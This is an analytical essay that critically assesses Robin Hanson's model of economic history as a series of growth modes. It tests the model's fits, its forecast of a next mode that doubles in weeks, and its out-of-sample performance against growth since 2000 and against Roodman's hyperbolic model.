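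Several geneticists think the bottleneck never happened. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, point out that Hu and colleagues found it only in African populations, although all living humans still shared the same ancestors at that date. They then constructed a population history with a mild decline instead of a sharp bottleneck, and it produced almost the same pattern of genetic variants as the bottleneck model. Two other methods recovered the mild decline from data simulated under this history, but FitCoal, the method Hu and colleagues used, inferred a severe bottleneck. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a model without the bottleneck fitted the data better than the bottleneck model.

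The original team replied in July 2026. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), they checked FitCoal against ten billion simulations and found it far more accurate than mushi, the program Deng and colleagues used for their alternative history. FitCoal also detected a simulated bottleneck that mushi missed. The team now reports no significant difference between African and non-African populations.

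If mushi is that inaccurate, the claim that the two histories produce nearly the same genetic pattern is less secure. But the test with a real bottleneck shows only that FitCoal can detect one. Deng and colleagues mainly objected that FitCoal also detects a bottleneck where none exists. Cousins and Durvasula found a better fit without a bottleneck, which is a separate objection. The bottleneck is therefore too doubtful to use as a data point.

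Even a real bottleneck might not change Hanson's series much, because it would describe only the ancestors of people alive today, and the series is meant to count every human. In the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer notes that human fossils from this period exist in many parts of the world. He would expect a wider gap in the fossil record if the change in climate had been severe everywhere. Other human groups may have kept their numbers while our ancestors declined, in which case the foraging growth rate would hardly change.

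## How the modes are fitted and joined

Hanson fits the 54-point series with two formulas that differ in how they join one mode to the next. For each, Hanson chooses the parameter values that minimise the squared differences between the logarithms of the curve and the estimates. A 20% miss therefore counts the same in 5000 BC, when world product was half a billion dollars, as in 2000, when it was 41 trillion. Without logarithms, the fit would depend almost entirely on the last few decades.

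### A sum of four exponentials

The simpler formula gives world product in year *t* as the sum of four terms, one for each mode. Each term has the form *A* × 2^(*t*/*T*), where *T* is the mode's doubling time and *A* sets its size, so there are eight numbers to choose. Hanson dates each mode from the year when its term becomes the largest.

| Mode | Doubling time | Largest term from | Speed-up factor | Growth of world product |
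|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | start of series | – | 8.7 doublings |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | about 270 | 7.5 doublings |
| (unnamed) | 58 years | 1730 | about 15 | 3.2 doublings |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | about 4 | more than 6.3 doublings |

Hanson explained to Finney that the last column compares world product at the end of a mode's period with what the earlier modes alone would have produced by then. The figure for industry is a minimum because that mode has not ended.

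Hanson reports an average error of 1.8%, but the fitted curve often misses the estimates by more than 2%. In De Long's table, world product falls to a medieval low of $32.1 billion in 1300. The curve has no such dip, and if it matches the series around 1730, it gives about $41 billion for 1300, nearly 30% too high. The 1.8% is presumably measured on the logarithmic scale. If it is the average squared error, a typical miss would be about 13%. The figure is still useful for comparing one formula with another. Hanson attributes most of the error to swings in the data that last roughly 500 to 1,500 years.

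The 58-year term has no obvious historical counterpart, and Hanson's table labels it "??". It is included to slow the transition to industry. When a formula adds two exponentials, the difference between their growth rates determines how long the switch from one to the other takes. With only farming and a 15-year industrial mode, industry would go from 10% to 90% of the total in about 97 years, but De Long's figures show a much longer acceleration. World product doubled about every 260 years between 1500 and 1700, every 120 years in the eighteenth century, every 38 in the nineteenth and every 26 in the first half of the twentieth.

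A mode that doubles every 58 years takes almost 400 years to grow from 10% to 90% of the total when farming is the only other mode, so it can account for the early part of this acceleration. When Hanson left it out and used three terms, the fit was visibly much worse. But if it were a real mode, the hundredfold pattern would not hold, because the last two speed-ups would be only about 15-fold and 4-fold.

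### The transition power

Hanson's other model keeps three exponentials and lets the sharpness of each switch vary. It joins two quantities *x* and *y* with a CES combination:

*C* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

Economists normally use this formula to model a producer's output from two inputs, such as labour and machines. The exponent *a*, the transition power, reflects how easily one input can replace the other. When *a* is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. When *a* is very large, *C* is close to whichever quantity is larger, so growth switches abruptly when the new term overtakes the old one. When *a* is between 0 and 1, each input makes the other more useful and the switch is gradual. To join three modes, Hanson combines foraging with farming using one power, then combines the result with industry using another.

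Suppose that an old term grows by 1% a year and a new one by 10%. The growth rate of the combination depends on the relative size of the terms and on the power:

| Size of new term relative to old | *a* = 2.4 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.094 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| One tenth | 1.0% | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Equal | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Ten times | 10.0% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| A million times | 10.0% | 10.0% | 8.1% |

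With a power of 2.4, nearly all the change in growth happens while the two terms are within a factor of ten of each other. With a power of 0.094, the new term already matters when it is a millionth of the old one, and the old term still holds growth back when it is a millionth of the new one. These are the two powers that Hanson obtains for farming and industry:

| Mode | Doubling time | Overtakes earlier modes | Speed-up factor | Growth of world product | Transition power |
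|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | start of series | – | 8.9 doublings | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 | 7.6 doublings | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 | more than 9.2 doublings | 0.094 |

The CES model's average error is 1.7%, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller than the sum's. Both models have eight adjustable numbers, because the CES model replaces the two for the 58-year term with two transition powers. If the errors at the 54 points were independent, this improvement would make the data about eleven times as likely under the CES model as under the sum. But the errors tend to stay in the same direction for centuries, so the real advantage is much smaller. Hanson prefers the CES version, mainly because every mode in it has an interpretation. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he still says that both formulas fit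 well, and he draws the same conclusion about how farming and industry differed.

The conclusion is that farming competed with foraging for land and labour and replaced it, while industry complemented farming. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology then improved farming.

The numbers behind this reading hardly depend on the disputed prehistoric populations, since Hanson's earlier fit to Deevey's figures gave the same two powers. The interpretation is less secure, because a low power fits any slow transition, whatever its cause. Industry spread from Britain to other countries over about two centuries, so the world total would have changed gradually even if each country had switched abruptly. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel says he would not expect the world's growth curve during such a change to look like two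 exponentials added together, partly because innovations spread so messily. The figure of 0.094 may therefore measure the spread of industry between countries more than the relationship between industry and farming.

### Growth during a transition

The CES formula determines how fast the economy grows at each stage of a transition. Let *x* grow at the rate *g* and *y* at the faster rate *h*. The logarithm of *C* is ln(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)/*a*, and differentiating it with respect to time gives

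growth of *C* = (1 − *w*) × *g* + *w* × *h*, where *w* = *y*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*).

Total growth is therefore a weighted average of the two modes' rates, where *w* is the weight of the new mode. When the two terms are equal, *w* is one half for any power *a*. The ratio *w*/(1 − *w*) equals (*y*/*x*)^*a*, which grows at the constant rate *a* × (*h* − *g*). The weight therefore follows an S-curve and takes 4.39/(*a* × (*h* − *g*)) years to rise from 10% to 90%.

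Under the formula, the weight stays near one half as *a* approaches zero, so the growth rate approaches the average of the two terms' growth rates. Hanson's May 2000 draft mistakenly describes the case *a* = 0 as the product of the two terms, which would make the growth rate their sum.

With the fitted values, the farming transition takes about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90%, and the industrial transition takes about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234. The farming transition is the sharper one when measured in economic doublings. It lasts fewer than three doublings of the farming economy, while the industrial transition lasts as long as 68 doublings at industry's final rate.

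In the model, the economy can double every 15 years while moving toward a mode that doubles every 6.3 years, because the transition from farming to industry is gradual. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years corresponds to continuous growth of 11% a year, and farming's 909 years to 0.08%. At the transition's midpoint in 2020, the growth rate is the average of the two, about 5.5%, or a doubling time of 12.5 years. The fitted curve passes through a 15-year doubling time in about 1987. Finney had doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years, because stock prices, his rough guide to industrial growth, had taken 15 to 20 years to double for most of the century. Hanson replied that growth in the middle of the transition is only half of what it will be at the end.

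The final rate is hard to estimate from data that stop before the midpoint. Early in an S-curve, growth rises almost exponentially, which shows how quickly the new mode is gaining weight but not where growth will level off. The 6.3-year figure therefore depends heavily on how much the acceleration had begun to slow by 2000, and the CES curve fits the data poorly over the preceding half-century. In De Long's series, to which the curve was fitted, growth slowed over that period, with world product doubling about every 13 years between 1950 and 1975 and every 17 years between 1975 and 2000. The curve has growth speeding up instead, with a doubling time of 17 years in the earlier period and 15 in the later one.

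Finney also asked whether farming could still have been producing more than industry in 2000, as a midpoint of 2020 seems to imply. The question would make sense for the simple sum, where each term is a part of the economy. In the CES model, the terms are more like two inputs that multiply each other's effect, and they don't add up to the total. With a power of 0.094, two equal terms combine to about 1,600 times the size of either. The midpoint is the date when a 1% increase in either term would raise world product by half a per cent.

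The CES model removes the unexplained 58-year term, but it makes the industrial term harder to identify. That term doubles every 6.3 years, which implies about 30-billion-fold growth between 1800 and 2020. Even if the process was science, as Hanson suggests, no count of people, papers or machines is likely to have grown that much. The 15-year industrial term in the simple sum is easier to match to something real, such as the number of scientific journals.

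### Whether farming was one exponential

If farming was a single exponential mode, its doubling time should have stayed the same. De Long's figures appear to contradict this. World product doubled about every 10,800 years between 10,000 and 5000 BC, every 965 years between 5000 BC and AD 1, and every 700 years between AD 1 and 1700.

In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Paul Christiano argues for continuous acceleration. World product grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold (5^(10,000/1,700)) over the previous ten thousand years, but De Long's figures show only 50-fold growth. Christiano argues that the estimates are uncertain, but not nearly enough to explain the gap.

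This is a good argument against an exponential that ran unchanged from 10,000 BC to 1700. Hanson's farming mode, however, does not overtake foraging until about 4800 BC, and the industrial transition begins to raise growth before 1700. Both fitted models keep farming's doubling time constant and still produce the falling pattern:

| Period | De Long's series | Sum of four | CES combination |
|---|---|---|---|
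| 10,000–5000 BC | 10,800 years | 6,000 years | 13,700 years |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 965 years | 1,070 years | 1,000 years |
| AD 1–1700 | 700 years | 620 years | 700 years |

The first period is almost entirely foraging, and the CES model fits it better than the sum does because its switch to farming is sharper. The last period includes the years 1500 to 1700, when world product was already doubling every 260 years. If the comparison ends in 1500, the doubling time since AD 1 is 900 years. At that rate, world product would have grown 47-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1, compared with 36-fold in De Long's figures, so the gap in Christiano's calculation almost disappears.

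Christiano accepts that a story with two revolutions needs the second to have started by 1500. He also considers the possibility that the estimate for AD 1 is wrong. If the economy only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation predicts 100-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years, which he finds far more plausible. The evidence for acceleration also depends on De Long's income estimates, because population alone hardly accelerated. It doubled about every 980 years between 5000 BC and AD 1 and about every 920 years from then until 1700.

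In a more formal test, Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic growth equation, with population in place of world product, to the estimates up to 1700. The exponent, which is zero for exponential growth, came out between about −0.2 and 0.5, so the data are compatible with both steady exponential growth and moderate acceleration. Christiano thinks this is a poor method because growth rates between neighbouring dates are mostly noise, and he would compare widely spaced dates instead. Garfinkel replies that one fast millennium could also be noise, but he gives his own result little weight because the data are so bad.

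As far as Garfinkel can tell, the population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book. They rise at a suspiciously steady rate, from 7 million in 4000 BC to 14 million in 3000 BC, 27 million in 2000 BC and 50 million in 1000 BC, which is close to one doubling every thousand years. Whoever produced these figures may have assumed a steady rate. If so, the constant farming doubling time of 909 years in Hanson's model reflects that assumption.

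Growth is much less regular in the later part of the series. World product grew fast enough to double every 450 years between 1000 and 500 BC, every 4,700 years between AD 1 and 500, and every 600 years over the next five centuries. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson says that the model implies smooth growth in an economy's productive capacity, even if rare disasters temporarily prevent people from using it. This allows for plagues and collapsing empires, but it also makes the model harder to test. De Long's series estimates actual output, so a slump in it counts against a steady mode only if separate evidence shows that capacity also fell.

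### The comparison with hyperbolic growth

Hanson reports an average error of 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which has three adjustable parameters, against 1.7% and 1.8% for the models with eight. Some of this difference comes from the extra parameters, and some from treating the hyperbola as a fixed function of the date. If a plague delays growth by a century, a fixed curve is a century ahead of the data from then on. The curve is also extremely steep as it approaches infinity in 2004, just after the series ends, so small errors in timing produce large errors in output.

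Roodman's version avoids this problem by forecasting each observation from the one before it, so a setback changes the starting point for later growth and is not repeatedly counted as an error. Its growth rate is the hyperbolic rate, *s* × *y*^*B*, plus a constant *δ* for losses such as depreciation and a random shock at every moment. With data from 10,000 BC onwards, Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, ignoring *δ*, an economy ten times as large would grow about three and a half times as fast. Switching from his own series to De Long's, with both ending in 2000, lowered the estimate only from 0.60 to 0.52.

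Most of the observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulated histories, which is impressive for a model with four adjustable numbers. It is less good at predicting the industrial revolution. When Roodman fitted the model to the data up to 1700 and forecast output in 1820, actual output was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, as he reports in Coefficient Giving's article. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he puts the *p*-value at about 0.1, meaning that the model would produce a result at least that extreme about one time in ten.

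That result alone would not be strong evidence of a break. But the model also underestimated output in 1870 and 1913, each time after Roodman had refitted it to all the earlier data. All three observations were above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, the chance of three such surprises in a row somewhere among the 14 dates he tested would be only about 1%. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past.

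The model errs in the other direction after 1990, when growth was slower than it predicts. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which also uses De Long's figures, finds that growth over the last half-century fell far behind the long-term trend. Hanson's CES curve also predicts faster growth than occurred at the end of the twentieth century, so the recent slowdown does not favour either model.

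Roodman's statistical tests firmly reject a single exponential covering the whole of history, but Hanson rejects that too. A fairer test would compare the stochastic hyperbola with a sequence of modes that also has random shocks. Christiano expects the hyperbola to do better, because it has fewer parameters and because three exponentials fit the data after 1500 "terribly". A simple sum of three exponentials does fit those data badly, and Hanson discarded it for that reason. The CES version fits better, but it needs two additional parameters, the transition powers.

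Such a comparison is difficult because Hanson never specifies what the errors should look like. In the same discussion, Roodman explains that if world product equals some function of time plus an error, and the error can be anything, then every function fits, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline. A model is testable only if it includes an assumption about how the errors behave. The usual assumption is that they are independent, so one error does not help predict the next. Long runs of errors on the same side of the curve then suggest that the curve has the wrong shape. Roodman finds that almost all of the literature on long-run growth, including Hanson's paper, does not deal with this, and names Michael Kremer's 1993 study of population as the only earlier exception.

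Hanson describes swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so his errors are clearly not independent. Thirty-one of the 54 points fall between 5000 BC and 1700. If each swing counts as roughly one independent observation, those 31 points contain as much information as four to thirteen independent ones.

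## From past speed-ups to a doubling time of weeks

Hanson turns the fitted modes into a forecast by assuming that two quantities come from distributions that stay the same over time. One is each mode's speed-up factor over the mode before it, and the other is the amount by which each mode multiplies world product before a faster mode replaces it. Each past value is then a sample of what the next one might be. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky sees no strong reason for modes to follow such a pattern, but he accepts the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess. When the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked on Overcoming Bias how surprising it would be if the series stopped, one reply put the probability between a quarter and a half.

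### The next doubling time

In the CES model, Hanson forecasts the next mode's doubling time by dividing industry's fitted doubling time, 6.3 years or about 329 weeks, by each past speed-up. The economic modes give only two speed-ups, so he adds a third, the step to foraging from animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. In the simple sum of exponentials, he starts from 15 years and has four speed-ups, because the unnamed 58-year term splits the step from farming to industry in two.

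| Model | Past step | Speed-up factor | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES | Animal brains to foraging | 152 | 2.1 weeks |
| CES | Foraging to farming | 246 | 1.3 weeks |
| CES | Farming to industry | 144 | 2.3 weeks |
| Sum | Animal brains to foraging | about 150 | 0.1 years (5 weeks) |
| Sum | Foraging to farming | about 270 | 0.05 years (3 weeks) |
| Sum | Farming to the 58-year term | about 15 | 1 year |
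| Sum | 58-year term to industry | about 4 | 4 years |

Hanson calls the CES result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". But three samples can agree closely by luck. If speed-ups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, these three give a 90% range for the next doubling time of about five days to five weeks. The same calculation with the four speed-ups from the sum of exponentials gives a range from less than a day to about 75 years. With a doubling time of 75 years, the next mode would be slower than the present one.

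The two formulas differ because of the 58-year term. If that term counts as a mode, the slowest of the sum's four results is about 80 times the fastest. If it is only part of a long transition, the doubling time falls directly from farming's 860 years to industry's 15, and another 57-fold drop would bring it to about three months. The results then range from three weeks to three months, without the slower ones of one and four years. Leaving out the 58-year term is reasonable because it has no obvious counterpart in history, but someone who thinks the early industrial period was a distinct mode should treat a doubling time of a year or more as a serious possibility.

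The IEEE Spectrum essay's forecast that the economy will double every "week to a month" follows only from industry's fitted doubling time of 6.3 years, not from the essay's own 15. But the 60-fold speed-up compares farming's doubling time with the observed 15 years. If industry is heading for 6.3 years, its speed-up over farming is 144-fold, and the slow end of the forecast should be 2.3 weeks.

The 2006 essay in Cato Unbound has a larger gap of the same kind. It puts the present doubling time at 15 years and the past speed-ups at over a hundredfold, then concludes that the economy should double every week or two in the next mode. That would take a speed-up of 390 to 780 times, more than any step the essay lists. The 2004 essay that Finney forwarded does start from the fitted doubling time of about six years to get its range of seven to sixteen days. But the lower end of that range depends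 on a 300-fold step from the expansion of the universe to the growth of animal brains, which is a weak basis for a claim about economies.

Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* extrapolates from the same history to a much slower mode. It uses the observed rate for industry, which makes the past speed-ups 250 and 60, and supposes that the factor falls to about a quarter each time. The next speed-up would be 15, and the economy would double every year. The essay finds some support in the growth of computing and the internet, which it also puts at about one doubling a year. It reasons that science, measured by the number of papers, was doubling every 15 years before the whole industrial economy did, so computing might now be growing at the rate the whole economy will reach later. The author calls this comparison "a shot in the dark".

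A falling speed-up factor is no better supported than a constant one. With the fitted industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, the past speed-ups are factors of 246 and 144. If the factor falls by the same proportion again, the next speed-up is about 84 and the new doubling time is four weeks. But including the earlier step from brain growth to hunting makes the sequence 152, 246 and 144, which does not fall steadily.

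The essay's argument for a declining speed-up factor is stronger. If the factor stayed constant, output would become infinite at a finite date. A mode that doubled every two weeks would complete nine doublings in about four months. The next mode, 150 times faster, would double roughly every two hours and end in less than a day, and all later modes together would take only minutes. The hundredfold pattern must therefore break down at some point, but the three past steps don't show whether that will happen before or after the next one.

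Hanson accepts that an infinite series of growth modes is unreasonable and asks only whether there might be one more. In the draft, he expects growth to reach fundamental physical limits at most a few decades after the next transition. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, he also applies the assumption to the length of the next mode, and finds that an economy doubling every month or faster would continue doing so for only a year or so "before something else changes".

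### The date of the transition

Hanson estimates the date by asking when industry will have grown as much as an earlier mode did. In the draft, he measures this growth in two ways. One compares world product with what the older modes alone would have produced. By this measure, in the CES model, foraging grew by 8.9 doublings and farming by 7.6. Industry passed farming's total in 1976 and foraging's in 1996, and had grown by more than 9.2 doublings by 2000. It would match the 16 doublings of animal brains in 2072, the only one of these dates that was still in the future when Hanson wrote.

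The other measure counts how many times a mode's own term doubles while it is the largest. Farming's term is the largest from 4856 BC to AD 2020, long enough for 7.6 doublings of 909 years each. Industry's term becomes the largest in 2020 and doubles every 6.3 years, so it needs about 48 years, until 2067, to double as many times.

| Earlier mode used as the sample | CES, by growth achieved | CES, by doublings while largest | Sum, by growth achieved |
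|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 1996 | 2075 | 2066 |
| Farming | 1976 | 2067 | 2032 |
| 58-year term | – | – | 1963 |
| Animal brains | 2072 | 2120 | 2162 |

The dates from the sum-of-exponentials model do not all follow from its fitted values. Foraging and farming differ by 1.2 doublings, so their dates should be 18 to 24 years apart, depending on how one counts, but they are 34 years apart. One of the two dates is probably a mistake.

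The choice of measure moves the CES dates by five to nine decades because the two counts start at different times. With a transition power as low as 0.094, industry's term raises world product long before it becomes the larger term. The measure of growth achieved includes all of that early contribution, while the other count does not begin until 2020. Hanson's assumption leaves open which measure should be similar from one mode to the next, and no theory of modes settles the question.

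Each date also depends on growth following the fitted curve. Industry needed another 6.8 doublings after 2000 to match the brains' 16. Reaching that total by 2072 requires an average doubling time of under 11 years. At a steady 15 years, the date would be about 2100, and at the 24 years that Hanson later reported for the period since 1980, it would be in the 2160s. The dates in the later essays also depend on an unstated acceleration. The IEEE Spectrum essay counts ten industry doublings by 2008 and forecasts the sixteenth by around 2075, but six more doublings at its own figure of 15 years would take until 2098. The 2004 essay equates "the next seven industry mode doublings" with seventy years, but seven doublings of 15 years take 105.

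Several of Hanson's essays describe the next transition as overdue. On Overcoming Bias, *Flexible Law Wins* calls it "already overdue" by the number of doublings, and *Outside View of Singularity* says it is "perhaps overdue" now and will be substantially overdue in a century. It is overdue in the sense that industry has multiplied world product more than foraging or farming did. Whether that makes a transition more likely in any given decade depends on how the number of doublings per mode is distributed. If modes nearly always end after seven to nine doublings, one that has reached ten should end very soon. But a mode that goes through more doublings than the two before it is also evidence that the number varies more than those two suggested.

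At the other extreme, a mode might have the same chance of ending during every doubling, however long it has lasted, so a transition could never be overdue. Two modes ended during the roughly 26 doublings of world product up to 2000, so that chance would be about 8% per doubling. The chance of a transition having happened would reach 50% after about nine more doublings, which would take more than 130 years at 15 years each and more than 200 at the recent pace.

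The forecast is therefore much vaguer about the date than about the speed. In June 1998 Hanson expected the transition in "the next 50 years or so", and most of the later versions allow about a century. A reader of *Testing My Growth Model* complained that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction. If growth jumped in 2130, Hanson would be right, but most people who had heard the forecast would not live to see it. A century without a transition would not clearly refute the forecast, because on Hanson's account the transition would then be more overdue.

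### How abrupt the change would be

The May 2000 draft illustrates the change with a mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks and has the same low transition power as the industrial mode. Hanson sets the start at 2041, but any other year would give a similar picture. In 2041 the growth rate rises by 6% of its previous value, for example from 6% a year to a little under 6.4%, which is too small a change to distinguish from an ordinary good year. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040. That earlier growth was some 28 doublings, or a few hundred million-fold.

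The 2004 essay gives yearly figures for a similar case. It assumes growth of 6% in 2039 and 2040, with typical fluctuations of half a percentage point. In 2041 growth rises by about the size of one such fluctuation. It then reaches 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046, by which time output is more than 25 times what it was in 2041. The timing is nearly the same in the 2008 version, where the economy begins to double annually within three years of a noticeable departure from the trend and might grow a million-fold within two more years.

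This abruptness follows from the short doubling time. Under the CES formula, the new mode's weight takes 6.34/(*a* × (*S* − 1)) old doubling times to rise from 10% to 90%, where *a* is the transition power and *S* the speed-up factor. For a present economy that doubles every 15 years, the formula gives the following lengths:

| Next doubling time | Power 0.094, as for industry | Power 1, a simple sum | Power 2.4, as for farming |
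|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 weeks | 3 years | 15 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 3 months | 17 years | 1.6 years | 8 months |
| 1 year | 72 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| 4 years | about 370 years | 35 years | 14 years |

If the next mode doubled once a year and arrived as gradually as industry did, the main part of the transition would take a lifetime. People would have decades to notice and adapt, even though the final growth rate would be far higher than any on record.

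In the shorter essays, Hanson replaces the formula with the rule of thumb that each transition took less time than one doubling of the previous mode. The Cato Unbound essay concludes that the next transition would take less than fifteen years. *Flexible Law Wins* shortens this to about five years, arguing that past transitions took less than a quarter of a doubling time. The fitted model does not quite support that fraction. By the 10% to 90% measure, the farming transition took only about 1% of a foraging doubling time, but the industrial transition took almost half of a farming one. The rule also adds little information beyond the size of the speed-ups, because in a simple sum of exponentials, any speed-up of more than about sevenfold makes the transition shorter than one doubling of the old mode.

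A transition power like farming's would remove most of the warning. Suppose the new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks and competes with the present economy for the same resources, as farming competed with foraging. When the new sector is one-eighteenth the size of the old economy, it adds only about 1.6 percentage points to the annual growth rate. Less than ten weeks later, the two are the same size. Watching the sector itself would help only a little, because six months before any given date it would have been about 2,500 times smaller. The two past transition powers differ by a factor of 25, so assuming the next one comes from the same distribution gives little basis for predicting which case will occur.

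### The great cycle rule

In an Overcoming Bias post on the "great cycle rule", Hanson describes another regularity in the same three modes, based on the cycle that people discuss most for each era. For foragers it is the ice ages, which recurred about every 100,000 years. For farmers it is the rise and fall of empires over two to three centuries, and for industry it is the business cycle of roughly five years. He finds that each cycle lasts about a quarter to a third of its mode's doubling time, though by his own round figures the ice-age cycle lasts two-fifths.

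The post adds that the typical group size in each mode has been roughly the square of the one before, rising from thirty for foragers to a thousand for farmers and a million for industry. If both patterns continued, the economy in the next mode would double about once a month and go through its main cycle in roughly a week. The typical group would number a trillion, more than a hundred times the world's present population. Hanson says he has no idea why the cycle pattern should exist and that these are "only very rough guesses".

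In the discussion on Overcoming Bias, one reader wrote that such weak clues amount to "cherry picking coincidences". Hanson evidently replied that cherry-picking requires picking, and that he was reporting all the big correlations he could see. That addresses a charge of hiding failures, but not the statistical problem that anyone who looks at enough features of three eras will find some that line up by chance. Choosing the "most discussed" cycle also leaves plenty of room for a match.

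Another commenter asked what could cause the pattern. Forager population growth presumably did not control the timing of the ice ages, so some unknown factor would have to set both, and also make the forager doubling time fit the sequence of speed-ups. A third commenter offered a partial mechanism based on systems of interacting parts described by linear equations, in which the same set of numbers determines how fast the whole grows and how fast it oscillates. If a new mode sped up every interaction by the same factor, cycles and doubling times would shrink together, but the commenter saw no obvious reason why it should. The mechanism could apply to empires and business cycles, which arise within the economy, but hardly to the ice ages.

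## How the model has predicted growth it was not fitted to

A formula with eight adjustable numbers can fit 54 data points closely and still predict the next one incorrectly. Hanson checked for this in the May 2000 draft by refitting both formulas to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts for the twentieth century with De Long's figures.

### The twentieth century, forecast from data up to 1900

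In the series, world product rose 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The sum of four exponentials forecasts a 35-fold rise, and the CES combination forecasts a 22-fold rise. World product grew by about 2.7% a year between 1875 and 1900, and another century at that rate would have multiplied it only 14-fold. Both formulas therefore forecast an acceleration that had not yet happened in 1900.

The CES combination, which Hanson prefers, fell short mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in about 2060, compared with 2020 when fitted to the full data. Its estimate of industry's final doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3. Hanson concludes that the model's growth rates are more reliable than its dates.

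That is a lot to conclude from one comparison. About 40 of the 54 points are in both fits, so we should expect some agreement between them. Industry's final growth rate, 11% a year, is four times the fastest growth in the data ending in 1900, so those data are an even weaker guide to that rate than the full series. Hanson gives no margin of error for the final rate or the midpoint. When the data barely constrain the answer, a computer search that starts from the full-data values can also stop close to them, which might be why the doubling time stayed about the same.

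Hindsight also helped, because Hanson knew how the twentieth century had gone when he chose the formulas. He had dropped a sum of three exponentials because it fitted the whole series badly. The allowance for new goods makes the test easier too. It roughly doubles the century's rise in world product, from about 19-fold to 37-fold. De Long spread the allowance evenly over the years before and after 1900, so a model fitted to the earlier part would tend to carry it forward.

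### A prediction about prehistory

In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson says that his model predicts a smooth acceleration in growth from around 100,000 years ago to nearly full farming speed about 5,000 years ago, like the acceleration between 1600 and 1900. Many archaeologists used to think that a revolution in human behaviour occurred about 50,000 years ago. Hanson sees support for the smoother path in reports that hunters in South Africa made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan held artefacts typical of much later sites.

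The prediction assumes that the two transitions were about equally gradual, measured in doublings of the older economy, and it does not follow from either fitted formula. In the CES fit, the switch to farming is so sharp that the growth rate does not reach twice the foraging rate until about 7900 BC. In the simple sum, it reaches that level around 11,700 BC. The finds are evidence against a sudden change in behaviour, but spears and settlements do not measure economic growth, and a gradual build-up fits a model of continuous acceleration at least as well.

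### Growth since 2000

The years since 2000 are a better test, because nobody could have used them to choose the formulas. The comparison below is a new calculation from Hanson's published parameters and later growth figures. In the CES model, world product grows by 5.0% a year in 2000 and 5.7% a year in 2025, rising about 3.8-fold over those 25 years.

Actual growth was much slower, at 3.5% a year, which gives a 2.4-fold rise over the period and a doubling time of just under 20 years. These figures compound yearly rates from two sources. The rates up to 2018 come from DBnomics' *World* (2022), a copy of figures from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the later rates come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Like De Long's series, both sources weight countries at purchasing-power parity, which corrects for differences in prices.

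The IMF figures include no allowance for new goods like De Long's, so a fair test of the model requires adding one. Adding his 0.7 percentage points a year raises average growth to 4.2% and the growth in world product to about 2.9-fold, but the CES forecast is still a third too high. New goods would have to add 1.8 points a year to close the gap. Over two centuries, that rate would produce a gain of nearly 40-fold, compared with fourfold under De Long's allowance.

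Longer comparisons show where the curve goes wrong. All the rates in this table are continuous, and the measured ones include the allowance for new goods:

| Period | Measured growth | CES combination | Sum of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 5.2% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 5.7% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| 1970–1980 | 4.4% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.0% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
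| 2000–2007 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| 2007–2025 | 3.9% | 5.4% | 4.5% |

The change of source in 2000 makes little difference. For the 1990s, before the allowance, De Long's figures give growth of 3.3% a year and the IMF's give 3.2%.

At the end of 2007, the CES model was still almost exactly right. The whole shortfall since 2000 has built up after that year. The financial crisis and the pandemic explain part of it, and Hanson's model allows for such disasters. But growth was also too slow in the calmer years between them, averaging 4.2% with the allowance from 2011 to 2019, compared with 5.4% on the model's curve. The IMF expects measured growth of 3.1% in 2031, when the curve reaches 5.8%.

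The simple sum has done better than the other formula at predicting growth outside the data used for the fit. It implies a 3.1-fold rise since 2000, within 10% of the 2.9-fold rise with new goods included, and it was also closer in the test on the twentieth century. Its industrial mode doubles every 15 years, and it forecasts a doubling time of between a few weeks and four years for the next mode.

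Hyperbolic growth has fared worse than either. When Roodman fitted his model to De Long's series up to 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2022. With his own series up to 2000, the median was 2031, and adding data up to 2019 moved it 16 years later, to 2047. He also finds that world product has fallen below the model's typical forecasts since 1960, even when each forecast uses only earlier data.

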